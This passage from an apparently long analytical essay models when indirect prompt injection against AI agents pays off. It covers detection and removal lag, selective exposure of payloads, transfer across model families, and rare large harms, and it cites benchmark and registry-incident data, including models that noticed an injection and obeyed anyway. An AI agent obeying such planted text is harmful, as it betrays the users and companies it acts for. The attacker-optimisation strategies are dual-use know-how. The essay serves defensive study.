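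But the searches were biased toward crude attacks. Google began with known prompt injection phrases, and so did Khodayari and colleagues. This is partly why 99 percent of the instructions in the census openly tried to replace the model's task. Kurakin and colleagues found that well-known payloads had stopped working on leading models by mid-2025, so an attacker who tests payloads before publishing them has little reason to use the old phrases. The $3 licence page presented its fee as a routine step in fixing an error, and a search for familiar phrases could easily miss such text. Khodayari and colleagues describe their count as a lower bound for these reasons.

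Criminal forums provide some evidence of activity that isn't publicly visible. *Proofpoint flags underground AI prompt injection tools* (Tarre, 2026) reports that the security company Proofpoint saw people developing and selling indirect prompt injection tools on closed forums. Cybersecurity Dive gives the price as $150 a month. At the running example's payout, four hijacks a month would cover the subscription. However, the seller makes money whether or not the customers do, and the tools also produce emails, PDFs and calendar invitations, which suit targeted attacks. Sophos has seen more offers to hire AI specialists on such forums since January 2026, but reports that only a limited number of criminals so far use generative AI for deception.

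Both explanations could be true. The first currently looks stronger for theft through ordinary web pages. The second is more plausible for software packages, private messages and sites that require a login, which neither scan of Common Crawl was meant to cover.

Payment records would be the most direct test of whether planted instructions make money. Transfers to a public cryptocurrency address are visible to anyone, so researchers could compare them with the amount that a payload requests. Thousands of transfers of about 0.0012 ether would indicate that the scheme was working. If many capable agents had visited the page and the wallet was still nearly empty, it was probably failing. Only payment processors could make this comparison for card payments.

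Researchers could also run decoy agents that deliberately obey planted instructions and carry fake credentials that raise an alarm when someone tries them. If the decoys visited many packages and pages and nobody took the credentials, attacks there would probably be rare. If attackers took the credentials but never tried them, the obstacle would be the work that follows a hijack. If attackers tried them quickly and repeatedly, that would suggest somebody had found a way to profit.

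A third test would examine a random sample of pages without first filtering for known phrases. Khodayari and colleagues judged machine-learning detectors too expensive to run on 1.2 billion pages, but a million would be manageable. A sample of that size should contain about eight pages of the kind they found, so finding 80 would show that the phrase list misses most planted instructions. The sample would probably still miss an attack that appears on one page in ten million.

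Continued investment by the same attacker would be weaker evidence of profit. Kanich and colleagues reasoned this way about Storm's pharmacy spam. Unit 42 reported the running-shoe site in March 2026, and by July Zscaler had connected it to nine others. Someone evidently thought the idea was worth repeating, but ten small websites cost so little to run that their owner could keep them online without ever being paid.

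## How detection limits a campaign

The running example assumes that agents read the carrier 100,000 times. In practice, reading stops soon after someone notices the payload and reports it to whoever can delete it. A popular carrier reaches victims faster, but people also report it sooner.

### Successes before the first report

Suppose each eligible read ends in one of three ways: the agent carries out the payload (probability p), the read leads to a useful report (probability r), or nothing happens. A report is useful if it reaches someone who can remove the carrier and that person believes it.

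The first report takes 1/r eligible reads on average, just as a die takes six throws on average to show a six. A share p of reads succeed, so the expected number of successes by then is:

successes before the first report = p × 1/r = p/r

If p is 1 percent and r is 0.1 percent, the first report takes 1,000 eligible reads and the attacker gets 10 successes. The carrier's popularity doesn't appear in the formula because extra readers speed up successes and reports equally. A thousand eligible reads might take six minutes in a very popular package and a year on an obscure page, but the attacker can expect 10 successes from either.

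This result holds only if a page gets enough reads to make a report likely. A page that gets 300 eligible reads in its lifetime has a 26 percent chance of producing a report, and the attacker can expect 2.6 successes before any report, compared with 3 if nobody ever reported anything. Reports therefore do little to limit small carriers, which usually run out of readers first.

Ten successes is also only an average. At these rates, one campaign in 11 gets no successes before the first report, while about 6 percent get 30 or more.

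### While the text stays up

Agents go on reading the carrier until someone removes it, so the total is:

total successes = p/r + p × eligible reads per hour × removal lag

With a lag of 24 hours, a carrier with 100 eligible reads an hour adds 24 successes to the first 10, while one with 10,000 an hour adds 2,400. The next table, which also uses assumed inputs, shows how the total changes if defenders improve either reporting or removal by a factor of ten.

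| Eligible reads per hour | r = 0.1%, 24-hour lag | r = 1%, 24-hour lag | r = 0.1%, 2.4-hour lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.2 | 1.2 | 10.0 |
| 100 | 34 | 25 | 12.4 |
| 10,000 | 2,410 | 2,401 | 250 |

For the most popular carrier, a tenfold increase in reporting prevents nine hijacks, while a tenfold cut in the lag prevents 2,160. For the least popular, faster removal makes almost no difference. The reporting term and the lag term are equal when there are 1/r eligible reads during the lag, which here means about 42 an hour. Above that rate, faster removal prevents more hijacks than a detector that produces more reports. A detector that stops agents from obeying reduces both terms because it lowers p.

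At $40 per hijack, the attacker would earn $96,400 from the most popular carrier with a 24-hour lag. The platform would have to remove the text within about 70 minutes of the first report to keep the attacker from recovering a $5,000 placement cost.

The model assumes that reads are independent, that p, r and the reading rate stay constant, and that reviewers believe the reports. Independence is doubtful, since many copies of one model may all miss the same payload and never report it. If reviewers believe only one report in five, the rate of useful reports is a fifth of the raw rate.

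The model may also overestimate the attacker's successes, because agents that lack the necessary permission can still notice the text. In the running example, these agents account for nine reads for every eligible one. If their reads led to reports at the same rate, the first report would arrive after 100 eligible reads instead of 1,000, and the attacker would have one success by then instead of 10. Security companies' scanners can also find a payload before any agent reads it.

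### How many readers report

Khodayari and colleagues tested planted instructions on 13 models and also counted how often a model's answer explicitly identified the injection. The last column below shows p/r, assuming that one warning in 250 led to a useful report.

| Models | Obeyed | Warned | Successes before the first report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 4.2% | 4.8% | 219 |
| Medium | 0.6% | 20.7% | 7 |
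| Large | 1.2% | 13.8% | 21 |
| Closed-source | 0.6% | 25.1% | 6 |

If every warning led to a useful report, the attacker would average less than one success with any of these groups. But each warning appears only to one user, who wanted a page summarized and may not know whom to tell. When an agent runs unattended, nobody may see the warning at all. If the attacker owns the website, complaining to its owner is useless. For closed-source models, a report rate of 0.1 percent requires about one warning in 250 to reach the right person. No published study seems to have measured the actual share.

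The warning rates probably also make the models look better than they are, since nearly all the instructions in that test openly told the model to abandon its task. A payload that resembles ordinary documentation should produce fewer warnings.

A warning doesn't always prevent the hijack. In six of the 81 runs where a model obeyed the planted instruction, it recognised the instruction as planted and complied anyway, for example by switching to German. The formula p/r still works if some reads count as both a success and a report. A user who sees such a warning at least has a reason to check what the agent did.

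Reports of real malicious packages provide another estimate of the reporting rate. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes an attack on LiteLLM, a package on PyPI, the main public registry for Python software. Attackers used a stolen token to publish versions that collected passwords and keys. Those versions had more than 119,000 downloads, and 13 users reported them. That is one report per 9,200 downloads, or about 0.011 percent, roughly a tenth of the rate assumed above. This malware ran on installation, which may be easier or harder to notice than a planted sentence.

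The timing of the reports also conflicts with a constant rate of reports per download. At one report per 9,200 downloads, the first should have come after about 12 minutes, but it took 79. If downloads were steady and reports independent, a delay that long would happen in only about one in a thousand such attacks. The other 12 reports presumably followed as people traced the problem and word spread.

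A delay of this kind works like extra removal lag because it is measured in time, so a popular carrier gets more reads before it ends. With 10,000 eligible reads an hour, the attacker would get about 130 successes in 79 minutes, far more than the 10 given by p/r. The formula therefore probably understates an attacker's gain from a popular carrier before anyone complains. In the jqwik case, where the carrier did contain an instruction for agents, a user came across the hidden line two days after the release.

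### How quickly platforms remove malicious files

PyPI's review of the year (2025) also gives figures for the removal lag. PyPI processed more than 2,000 malware reports, 66 percent of them within four hours and 92 percent within 24, and the slowest took four days. PyPI's earlier *Inbound Malware Volume Report* (2023) gives a comparable figure of about eight hours for most reports. According to the Python Developer Tooling Handbook, PyPI has one full-time safety employee, who works with volunteer administrators and outside reporters, so an attack launched when few of them are working could easily wait for a response.

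Administrators quarantined the malicious LiteLLM versions 72 minutes after the first report. In a related attack on the package telnyx, the first report came after 1 hour 45 minutes and the quarantine took another 1 hour 57 minutes, even though it was automatic. PyPI's system gives extra weight to trusted reporters and blocks a package once the reports carry enough weight.

*A Difference Without a Distinction* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) collects removal times for 41 malicious releases from 12 attacks on npm and PyPI between 2018 and 2026. In each attack, someone used a maintainer's stolen account or token to publish new versions of an existing package. The releases stayed online for a median of 3.1 hours. Of the 41, 36 were online for less than a day, and the longest known time was two and a half days. These times start at publication, so they include the wait for the first report.

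Much of the exposure can come after detection, as one of the 12 attacks shows. At the end of March 2026, someone released two infected versions of axios, a popular JavaScript library for web requests. According to VentureBeat, the security company Socket flagged the attack within six minutes, but the first infections had taken only 89 seconds. Datadog Security Labs puts the whole exposure window at three hours. Over the same periods, an injection in a carrier with 10,000 eligible reads an hour would have given the attacker 10 successes before detection and 290 afterwards. Some of the time after Socket flagged the attack may have passed before npm received a report.

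The tampered Claude Code extension in Cursor's marketplace lasted longer, about 11 hours. Cursor's *Security notice* puts the number of affected users at 5,000 or fewer.

Marketplaces for agent skills also respond to reports. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026) confirmed 157 malicious skills in a snapshot of 98,380, and the marketplaces removed all of them after the researchers reported them. The removals show that marketplaces are likely to believe a security researcher's report, but not how long the skills had been available or how marketplaces handle complaints from ordinary users.

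Removal can take far longer when nobody is looking for the malware. *CHASE* (2026) mentions a PyPI package that stole cloud credentials from March 2021 until its discovery in November 2024. *Did I Vet You Before?* (2024), a study of Google's browser extension store, estimated that malware remained there for a median of 282 days.

The PyPI package had 37,100 downloads in more than three and a half years. LiteLLM's malicious versions had over three times as many in two and a half hours. Even if a platform quickly removes planted text from a popular carrier, the text may already have been read more times than it ever would be in an obscure one.

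An attacker who had put an injection in LiteLLM instead of malware might have earned very little. If agents read the text after 3 percent of the 119,000 downloads, as in the earlier estimate for packages, and a tenth of those reads were eligible, the attacker would have had about 360 eligible reads. At a 1 percent success rate, that is fewer than four hijacks, worth about $140. The removal times for malware may not apply to injections, though, because scanners can recognise code that steals keys, while a reviewer who receives a complaint about a sentence in a README has to judge whether it is an attack.

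### Text that nobody wants to remove

Planted instructions on the web last much longer than malicious packages. Khodayari and colleagues searched the Internet Archive for earlier copies of the pages where they had found instructions in October 2025.

| Time before October 2025 | Archived pages checked | Already held a planted instruction |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 9,236 | 93.1% |
| 6 months | 8,896 | 77.3% |
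| 12 months | 8,620 | 65.8% |

These figures are weak evidence of how long a malicious payload would survive, because site owners wrote about four-fifths of the instructions in this part of the census. An owner who tells crawlers not to train on a page wants the text to stay, and few visitors would think of reporting it, so r in the model is close to zero.

The method also over-represents long-lived text. The researchers began with pages that held an instruction in October and looked backwards, so they missed any instruction that appeared in June and disappeared in August. A payload that platforms always removed within a day would almost never enter the sample. The share of sampled instructions that had lasted a long time therefore doesn't show what share of new instructions last that long.

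Following the pages forward in time gives a lower figure. When the team revisited them in January 2026, about 34 percent of the instructions that had been in the page body as HTML elements were gone. Some had been in job listings that expired or forms that changed. Others may have been missing only because the site showed automated browsers a different page. Even this figure doesn't measure removal by defenders, since an instruction can disappear because its page is no longer needed.

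To measure how long malicious text survives, researchers would have to record payloads when they first appear, sort them by who placed them, and check each one repeatedly until it is gone. Common Crawl's monthly snapshots are too far apart for this if removal usually takes hours.

### Copies that remain

The total in the model stops growing once the platform removes the carrier, but agents may still find copies elsewhere. *Beyond Takedown* (Bae and Yagemann, 2026) measured this for software written in the programming language Go. Attackers had copied legitimate Go projects, added malicious code and published them on GitHub under other names. Go's tools normally download projects through a proxy run by Google, which keeps its own copies so that a program that builds today will still build next year.

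By June 2025, 74 of the malicious projects that the researchers had found through both GitHub and the proxy had disappeared from GitHub, but the proxy still served all of them in July. Of a wider set of 1,586 projects gone from GitHub by August, at least 99.4 percent had been available through the proxy in July. The smaller group is better evidence because the researchers checked the proxy after those projects had left GitHub. Google's Go team dealt with 1,377 of the malicious versions after the researchers reported their findings, so copies in a central proxy may be removable if someone asks.

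Other copies are more scattered, across package mirrors and build caches. *Cutting the Gordian Knot* (2026) found more than 4,500 malicious packages in the mirrors that copy PyPI for other users. Expert Insights' *Massive Supply Chain Breach Hits npm* describes how hosting companies such as Vercel had to clear their build caches, which store files to speed up later builds, after attackers compromised popular npm packages in September 2025. Security researchers spotted that attack in under an hour, and it earned the attackers only about $500.

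Many projects pin their packages, which means they record an exact version and keep installing it. This protects them from a malicious new release. PyPI estimates that 40 to 50 percent of LiteLLM installs were unpinned and took the latest version, so the rest avoided the attack. But a project that pins the malicious version will keep installing it from any cache or mirror that still has a copy. Datasets and web archives also keep old text. The Internet Archive, for example, has copies of planted instructions.

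Copies that remain after the original is removed can produce many hijacks over time, even with little traffic. Suppose the platform removes the carrier with 10,000 eligible reads an hour, but copies still get 1 percent of that traffic. At a success rate of 1 percent, the attacker gets one hijack an hour from the copies. After 100 days, they have produced 2,400 hijacks, as many as the original did during the 24-hour lag before its removal. The 1 percent traffic share is an assumption, and traffic to the copies would probably decline over time.

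Some copies, such as the planted file in a customer's Downloads folder mentioned earlier, are on users' own machines, where no registry can delete them. Forever Security's *Markdown Is the New Executable* warns that a website can place such a file on a visitor's computer without a click. According to KIberblick's *AGENTS.md im Downloads-Ordner kapert Agenten* (2026), npm has since removed the package named in the planted file's instructions. An agent that followed another copy of the file would therefore find no package to install. Defenders who can't find every copy of a payload can sometimes disable all of them by removing the package, website or account they depend on.

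Removing a malicious package works only while attackers cannot claim its name again. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) found at least 23 package names that language models still suggest after registries removed malware published under them. npm replaced 13 of these packages with placeholders. If a registry lets someone else claim such a name, agents may use it again.

Attackers can also make new copies themselves. *Technical Report* (2026) confirmed 76 malicious skills in a scan of ClawHub and observed the same skills returning under new names and authors. If the platform removes each copy only after a separate report, ten copies give the attacker ten times p/r. A platform that searches for matching text after the first report would prevent most of that gain.

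### Acting on fewer reads

An attacker may try to avoid notice by acting only some of the times an agent reads the planted text. Whether this helps depends on who reports the injection. Acting less often can reduce reports from victims who notice the damage, but not from readers who notice the text itself.

Suppose readers report the text in 0.05 percent of eligible reads, and 5 percent of victims report the damage. If the success rate p is 1 percent, victims' reports add another 0.05 percent, so the total report rate r is 0.1 percent and the attacker expects 10 successes before the first report. If the payload takes effect in only a tenth as many reads, p falls to 0.1 percent, but r falls only to 0.055 percent because the text is just as visible as before. The attacker then expects 1.8 successes before the first report.

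If the attacker could also hide the text from a random nine-tenths of readers, p and r would both fall by a factor of ten. The attacker would be back to 10 successes before the first report, but would wait ten times as long for them and get only a tenth as many during the removal lag. Hiding the text from readers at random therefore never increases the total number of successes in this model.

Limiting who sees a payload can benefit an attacker if it reduces reports more than it reduces successful attacks. Khodayari and colleagues note that a malicious site operator could show a payload only to certain AI agents and serve harmless content to everyone else. A package registry generally sends everyone the same file, so an attacker has less control over who receives the payload.

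Suppose that by choosing readers, an attacker gives up half the successes but avoids nine-tenths of the reports. The success rate is then 0.5 percent and the report rate 0.01 percent, so p/r rises from 10 to 50. The effect on the total depends on what happens after the report:

| Eligible reads per hour | Removal lag | Acting on every read | Acting selectively |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 24 hours | 34 | 62 |
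| 10,000 | 24 hours | 2,410 | 1,250 |
| 10,000 | 30 minutes | 60 | 75 |

When an injection is in popular content and platforms are slow to remove it, the attacker does better by taking as much as possible before removal than by hiding. Stealth is worth more when the content is less popular or removal is fast. If platforms remove injections faster, they will greatly reduce the damage from those in popular content, but the remaining attackers will have more reason to hide.

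Attackers can also withdraw their planted content early. Xygeni's *Risky Business* lists eight npm packages from August 2026 that disappeared between 17 minutes and 13 hours after publication, which the security company describes as a pattern of self-deleting packages. The first four lasted eight and a half hours on average, and the last four lasted 33 minutes. Early withdrawal can't increase the number of successes from a single carrier, because the attacker gives up every later read. It makes sense if the attacker would lose something else after a report, such as a publishing account or a payload that would work again in another carrier.

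Xygeni adds that people who had installed these packages could not report harm without revealing why they wanted them. An attacker who targets readers with something to hide lowers r without reducing the number of successes.

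## How the diversity of agents changes the threat

The profit equation uses one success rate for all readers. But agents built on the same model tend to obey or refuse the same text, so a campaign's result depends on which models its readers use and how similar those models are. Security researchers call a population with shared weaknesses a monoculture and have argued about the danger for more than twenty years.

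### The argument over Windows

*CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003) warned that the dominance of Microsoft's products was itself a security risk. If most computers run the same software, one flaw exposes them all. Bruce Schneier, a co-author, later compared this to the Irish potato famine, in which a single disease destroyed the only variety that farmers had planted.

By then Schneier also saw flaws in the argument. In *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture* (2010), he pointed out that computers with the same software still differ in their firewalls, updates and settings. Storm, the worm behind the spam campaign described earlier, infected at most 10 million of more than a billion possible victims. Agents that run on the same model also differ in their tasks, permissions and filters.

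Diversity also costs money, because a company with two operating systems needs experts in both. One system that experts have locked down can be safer than two that nobody fully understands. There are also few alternatives to choose from. Bradner (2004) doubted that an organisation could find more than three operating systems for its personal computers.

The US Air Force faced this choice when it planned to put nearly identical software on all its desktop computers. Fred Schneider reported on a workshop about the plan in *Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software* (2008). Its participants reasoned that a single configuration prepared by experts protects against attacks that exploit badly configured machines, but makes attacks that exploit software flaws more damaging. The workshop recommended going ahead and adding automated diversity, which randomly rearranges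 each computer's memory so that the same attack fails on most of them. Birman and Schneider later defended this combination in *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context*.

Giving agents a standard configuration with few permissions would reduce the eligible share of reads everywhere. Automated diversity, such as rearranging a program's memory, would probably help agents less than it helps ordinary software. Rearranging memory works because exploits depend on low-level details of the program, whereas a payload in plain English works through its meaning.

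The cost of diversity may be less of an obstacle than Schneier suggested. *Models and Measures for Correlation in Cyber-Insurance* (Bohme and Kataria, 2006) distinguishes failures correlated within one company from those correlated across companies. An insider's attack, for example, can affect many of one company's computers but nobody else's. The agents that read a broadcast injection work for many organisations, so correlation across companies matters more. Each company could standardise on one model and the population of agents would still be diverse, as long as the companies didn't all choose the same one.

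People who deploy agents may well choose the same model if it is the best. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, proved that when employers or lenders all screen applicants with the same algorithm, the overall quality of their decisions can fall, even if that algorithm is the most accurate for each of them alone. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) finds the common objections to monoculture in such decisions either mistaken or not decisive, and warns against a quick analogy with agriculture. Neither is about planted instructions, where the value of diversity depends on how often a payload that works on one model also works on others.

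### Choosing one payload for many models

Call a group of models that respond to payloads in much the same way a family. If families make up shares s₁, s₂ and so on of the eligible reads, and a payload succeeds on them at rates p₁, p₂ and so on, its average success rate is:

p = s₁p₁ + s₂p₂ + …

The attacker's best choice is the payload with the highest average success rate across all eligible reads. Suppose a payload succeeds in 3 percent of eligible reads by the family it was designed for. If 60 percent of that success rate transfers to other families, it succeeds in 1.8 percent of their eligible reads. The table applies these assumed rates to the running example, which also assumes 10,000 eligible reads, $40 per hijack and a placement cost of $5,000.

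| Readers | Average success rate | Profit |
|---|---|---|
| One family | 3% | $7,000 |
| Three equal families, no transfer | 1% | −$1,000 |
| Three equal families, 60% transfer | 2.2% | $3,800 |

Diversity makes the attacker lose money only if transfer is very low. With three equal families, the attacker breaks even at a transfer of 12.5 percent. Adding more families helps little when transfer is high. At 60 percent transfer, ten equal families would reduce the average only to 1.92 percent, and no number of families could reduce it below 1.8 percent.

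Real families differ in their shares and in how vulnerable they are to injection. In the next example, also invented, the attacker can choose among three payloads.

| Payload | Family A (60% of reads) | Family B (30%) | Family C (10%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Designed for A | 2.0% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 1.28% |
| Designed for B | 0% | 4.0% | 1.0% | 1.30% |
| General | 1.5% | 1.5% | 1.5% | 1.50% |

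Although A has twice as many readers, the payload for B does slightly better because B is easier to fool, so the most popular model is not always the best target. The general payload beats both overall, even though it is not the best choice against either of the larger families. It also suits an attacker who doesn't know each family's share of readers. No published figures seem to show which models read a given package or page.

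### How well payloads transfer

Dziemian and colleagues measured how well attacks from the Gray Swan competition transferred between models. They took up to nine successful attacks for each combination of model and scenario, 2,679 in all, and reran them against the 13 original models and two others.

| Attacks that had worked on | Success on Claude Opus 4.5 | Success on other models |
|---|---|---|
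| Claude Opus 4.5 (44 attacks) | At least 50% | 44–81% |
| GPT-5.1, GPT-5 and Grok 4 | 1–5% | Over 10% on every model |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | 0% | 1% on Claude Sonnet 4.5, 25–64% on more vulnerable models |

Attacks that broke the most robust model usually worked on other models too, while those that broke weak models seldom worked on strong ones. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that an attack can overcome strong safety training only by exploiting a more basic weakness in how models follow instructions, and that many models share such weaknesses.

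The group of nearly identical texts mentioned earlier, which succeeded in 21 of the 41 scenarios, also worked on nine models. One participant wrote all 63 texts. The next most widely applicable group worked in only eight scenarios and on five models.

Selection inflates the transfer rates. Every rerun attack had already succeeded at least once in the same scenario, but only about 3 percent of all attempts in the competition succeeded. Participants could also adapt a text that worked on one model for use on another, which would make the two models look more alike. The researchers also included each attack's original target in the reruns. Opus 4.5 fell for 2.5 percent of the 2,679 attacks, or about 67. At least 22 of those had first succeeded against Opus 4.5 itself, so the rate for attacks found on other models was at most about 1.7 percent.

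Korgul, Yang and colleagues (2025) avoided some of these problems in *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* by giving every model the same attacks. They combined 18 everyday tasks with 35 planted texts on copies of popular websites, and counted an attack as successful when the agent clicked a planted button or link. GPT-5 did so in 13 percent of the 630 combinations and DeepSeek-R1 in 43 percent. Attacks that worked on GPT-5 also worked on the other five models 82.5 percent of the time on average, compared with 39.1 percent for attacks that worked on DeepSeek-R1.

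This looks like the pattern in the competition, but much of the asymmetry comes from the difference in how many attacks worked on each model. Of the combinations, 80 worked on GPT-5 and 273 on DeepSeek-R1, and the published percentages imply that 71 worked on both. Those 71 are 89 percent of the attacks that worked on GPT-5 but only 26 percent of those that worked on DeepSeek-R1. If the two models' failures were unrelated, about 35 attacks would have worked on both, so the models do share weaknesses. Transfer from DeepSeek-R1 to GPT-5 is low mainly because so many attacks work on DeepSeek-R1 but not on GPT-5.

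Korgul and colleagues conclude that an attacker can develop payloads against the most robust agent and expect them to work on weaker ones. Developing them against a robust agent takes longer, since one attempt in 200 succeeded against Opus 4.5 in the competition, compared with one in 12 against Gemini 2.5 Pro. However, the attacker does this search only once, so it is part of the placement cost.

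Payloads optimised automatically against one model transfer less well. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) tested strings of text optimised on a small Qwen model to work across many tasks. They succeeded 47.5 percent of the time on that model, 36.0 percent on a larger Qwen model and 7.7 percent on Gemini 2.5 Flash, the most vulnerable model tested outside the Qwen family. The success rate on Gemini was therefore about 16 percent of the rate on the small Qwen model. If the attacker's payload in the three-family example transferred that well to both other families, the average success rate would be 1.3 percent, barely enough for a profit.

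*NameTrap* (2026) found wider transfer with text that leads coding agents to write insecure code without giving them explicit instructions. Text generated with one model worked at least once on another in 171 of 261 pairings, and in 68 it worked better on the other model than on the one used to generate it. An attacker can therefore develop the text on whichever model is cheapest. But a single success was enough for a pairing to count among the 171, so many of them could still have low success rates.

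### The same average with a wider spread

When an attacker can't tell in advance which payload will work, diversity among agents can make the number hijacked more predictable without changing the average. Suppose there are 100 model families, and each payload always works on one family and never on the rest. If 10,000 eligible reads come equally from all the families, every campaign hijacks 100 agents. If they all come from one family, 99 campaigns in 100 hijack none and the other hijacks all 10,000, which still averages 100 per campaign.

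Real populations lie between these extremes. Let ρ be the correlation between any two eligible reads. It is 0 if one agent's response reveals nothing about another's and 1 if they always respond alike. Each of the N eligible reads contributes p(1 − p) to the variance of the number of hijacks, and each of the N(N − 1) ordered pairs of reads contributes ρp(1 − p). The total is:

Var = Np(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)ρ]

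In this formula N counts only eligible reads. The standard deviation, the square root of the variance, shows how far a typical campaign falls from the average. With 10,000 eligible reads and a success rate of 1 percent, the average is always 100 hijacks, but the spread grows quickly:

| Correlation ρ | Standard deviation |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10 |
| 0.001 | 33 |
| 0.01 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 315 |

With 10,000 reads, even a correlation of 0.01 makes the spread ten times as wide, because the reads form about 50 million pairs. A correlation that small would be hard to detect in a small test.

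A campaign can't hijack fewer than zero agents, so a standard deviation of 315 around an average of 100 means many failures and a few very large successes. The exact distribution depends on the model chosen. Bohme and Kataria estimated correlation in network attacks with several models, including the beta-binomial, which lets the success rate vary from one campaign to the next. Under that model, with ρ at 0.1, about 53 percent of campaigns in the running example would hijack no agents. About 15 percent would reach the 125 hijacks needed to break even, and those campaigns would average around 600 hijacks.

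The attacker still loses $1,000 on average if they plant every payload in a carrier. But an attacker who could test each payload first, and publish only those that would at least break even, would make about $19,000 per published campaign, minus the cost of testing. Correlation makes testing more informative, because one copy of a model shows how the others are likely to respond. In a monoculture, the attacker can test on a single account.

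Adding families reduces the standard deviation slowly. If the correlation ρ is 0.1 within a family and zero between families, two equal families reduce the standard deviation from 315 to 223, three reduce it to 182, and four halve it. If the correlation between families is 0.06 instead, three families reduce the standard deviation only to about 270. These figures support Schneier's view that two varieties are little better than one.

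The correlation for broadcast injection is unknown, but two experiments suggest that different models can be closely correlated. The TRAP counts imply a correlation of about 0.35 between GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 when both receive the same planted text during the same task. Agents reading a public page have different tasks, which should lower the correlation.

In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) studied trading decisions and derived an equivalent formula for the average behaviour of a group. They gave seven models 64 market scenarios and removed the part of each decision that could be explained by the gap between an asset's price and its true value. What remained was so correlated across models that the average of even an unlimited number of agents would have had about half the variance of a single model. Pairs of more capable models were more correlated.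 Sharing a developer made no significant difference, but with only 21 pairs of models, the comparison could have missed a modest effect. Ross and colleagues leave open whether the pattern holds outside finance. If it does, buying agents from several leading developers would reduce the spread less than one would expect from the number of brands.

### Who notices, and who stays exposed

A varied population is more likely to include an agent that notices the payload. Suppose the attack's success rate is 1 percent, half of all model families lead to a useful report in 0.2 percent of eligible reads, and the other half never notice the payload. If every agent comes from the same family and that family notices, the attacker gets five hijacks before the first report, by the p/r formula. If that family doesn't notice, the attacker gets all 100 hijacks in the running example. The average is about 52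 if the two cases are equally likely. In an even mixture of the families, the report rate is 0.1 percent and the attacker gets only 10 hijacks before the first report.

An agent that obeys the planted text can benefit from a stranger's agent that recognises it. This may be the strongest argument for diversity, because it doesn't require payloads to fail on other models. In the test of real web instructions described earlier, closed models explicitly identified the injection about five times as often as small models.

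Diversity does not protect the weak agents before someone removes the payload. Adding weak models to a population of strong ones can make an attack profitable, as in the earlier example where a tenth of the eligible reads came from a weak model.

Choosing the newest or most capable models doesn't reliably prevent prompt injection. *INFUSE* (2026) tested 19 models and found that attacks succeeded 19.6 percent of the time on average. GPT-5 was compromised in 26.3 percent of runs, GPT-5.4 in 12.6 percent, and the much smaller GPT-5-Nano in 8.4 percent. A company that replaces its strongest model with a mixture should therefore check how well each model resists injections.

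Agents with different models can still share training data, tools and package registries. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) points out that separate models often have similar designs, overlapping training data and similar training methods. Common training data may help explain why six models all generated the same false repository address for two of the ten new projects tested earlier. If many agents use the same tool to turn web pages into plain text, they all lose the formatting that could show where a sentence was hidden. Agents may also get their packages from the same registry, so one malicious upload could reach all of them.

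The Air Force workshop warned that common standards are a monoculture too, because attackers study whatever is widespread. For example, agents share conventions for instruction files, so a payload written to look like one of these files could seem normal to agents from several developers.

The harness may also matter. In *NameTrap*, planted text transferred in about 70 percent of model pairings when the agents ran in Codex or Claude Code, but in 52 percent when they ran in OpenCode. Counting model families could therefore overstate how diverse a population of agents is.

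### Several payloads at once

So far we have assumed that the attacker plants one payload, but a page can hold several. In the example with three equal families and no transfer, one payload succeeds in 1 percent of eligible reads and the attacker loses $1,000. If the attacker plants three payloads, each designed for a different family, the success rate returns to 3 percent. The attacker then makes a profit of $5,000, even if each extra payload costs $1,000 to develop. This assumes that the payloads don't interfere with one another, but an agent that recognises one of them might distrust the whole page.

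How much protection diversity offers depends on how many different payloads an attacker needs. *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to measure this. It takes the smallest number of attacks that together compromise a chosen share of a group of models, and divides it by the number of models in the group. If two attacks can compromise 17 of 20 models, the score is 0.1. If each attack works on only one model, compromising 17 takes 17 attacks and the score is 0.85. Finding the exact minimum is impractical for large groups, so the paper estimates it by repeatedly searching for an attack that works on as many of the models not yet compromised as possible.

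They used this measure to study distillation, in which developers train one model on the outputs of another. In a small experiment, they trained 20 image classifiers of varied designs on labels produced by a single teacher. Afterwards, it took far fewer attacks to compromise 85 percent of the classifiers. Attacks on individual classifiers succeeded about as often as before, so testing each model alone would have missed the change. Groups of language models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 or Claude Opus also scored lower than their base models.

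These searches assumed the attacker had full access to the models, which a broadcast attacker doesn't have for closed models. The scores also cover a fixed group of models and count each model equally, whatever its share of real reads. A version for broadcast injection would weight each model by its eligible reads and use payloads that work across many tasks.

Extra payloads may also be easier to notice. If three payloads triple both the success rate, from 1 to 3 percent, and the report rate, from 0.1 to 0.3 percent, the attacker still gets 10 hijacks before the first report. But the attacker gets more hijacks between the report and the text's removal. With 100 eligible reads an hour and removal 24 hours after the report, three payloads would produce 72 hijacks in that period, compared with 24 for one payload.

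## When many small failures become one large harm

The attacker in the running example loses $1,000 on an average campaign, but the victims may lose far more. Suppose 300 of the 10,000 eligible reads come from agents that can delete a company's data, and each deletion costs the company $1 million. At a 1 percent success rate, a payload that requests deletion would cause $3 million of damage on average and earn the attacker nothing. The profit equation excludes this damage because it includes only what the attacker keeps.

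An average can also hide a rare windfall, like the theft of at least $150,000 from the Grok-linked wallet. If one eligible reader in the running example controlled a wallet with $200,000 that the attacker could keep, that wallet would add $2,000 to the average revenue and turn the $1,000 loss into a $1,000 profit. But 99 campaigns in 100 would miss the wallet and still lose $1,000 on average, so anyone who studied a few dozen campaigns would probably conclude that the attack lost money.

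An injection that rarely succeeds can still cause one large harm if a few of the hijacked agents have exceptional access, if hijacked machines act together, or if hijacked agents spread the payload.

### A few agents with exceptional access

Suppose 300 agents with administrator access each read the carrier once, and each has a 1 percent chance of obeying. If they fail independently, the chance that at least one obeys is:

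1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 95%

The table uses the beta-binomial model from the discussion of diversity to show how correlation changes that figure. Every row averages three hijacks per campaign.

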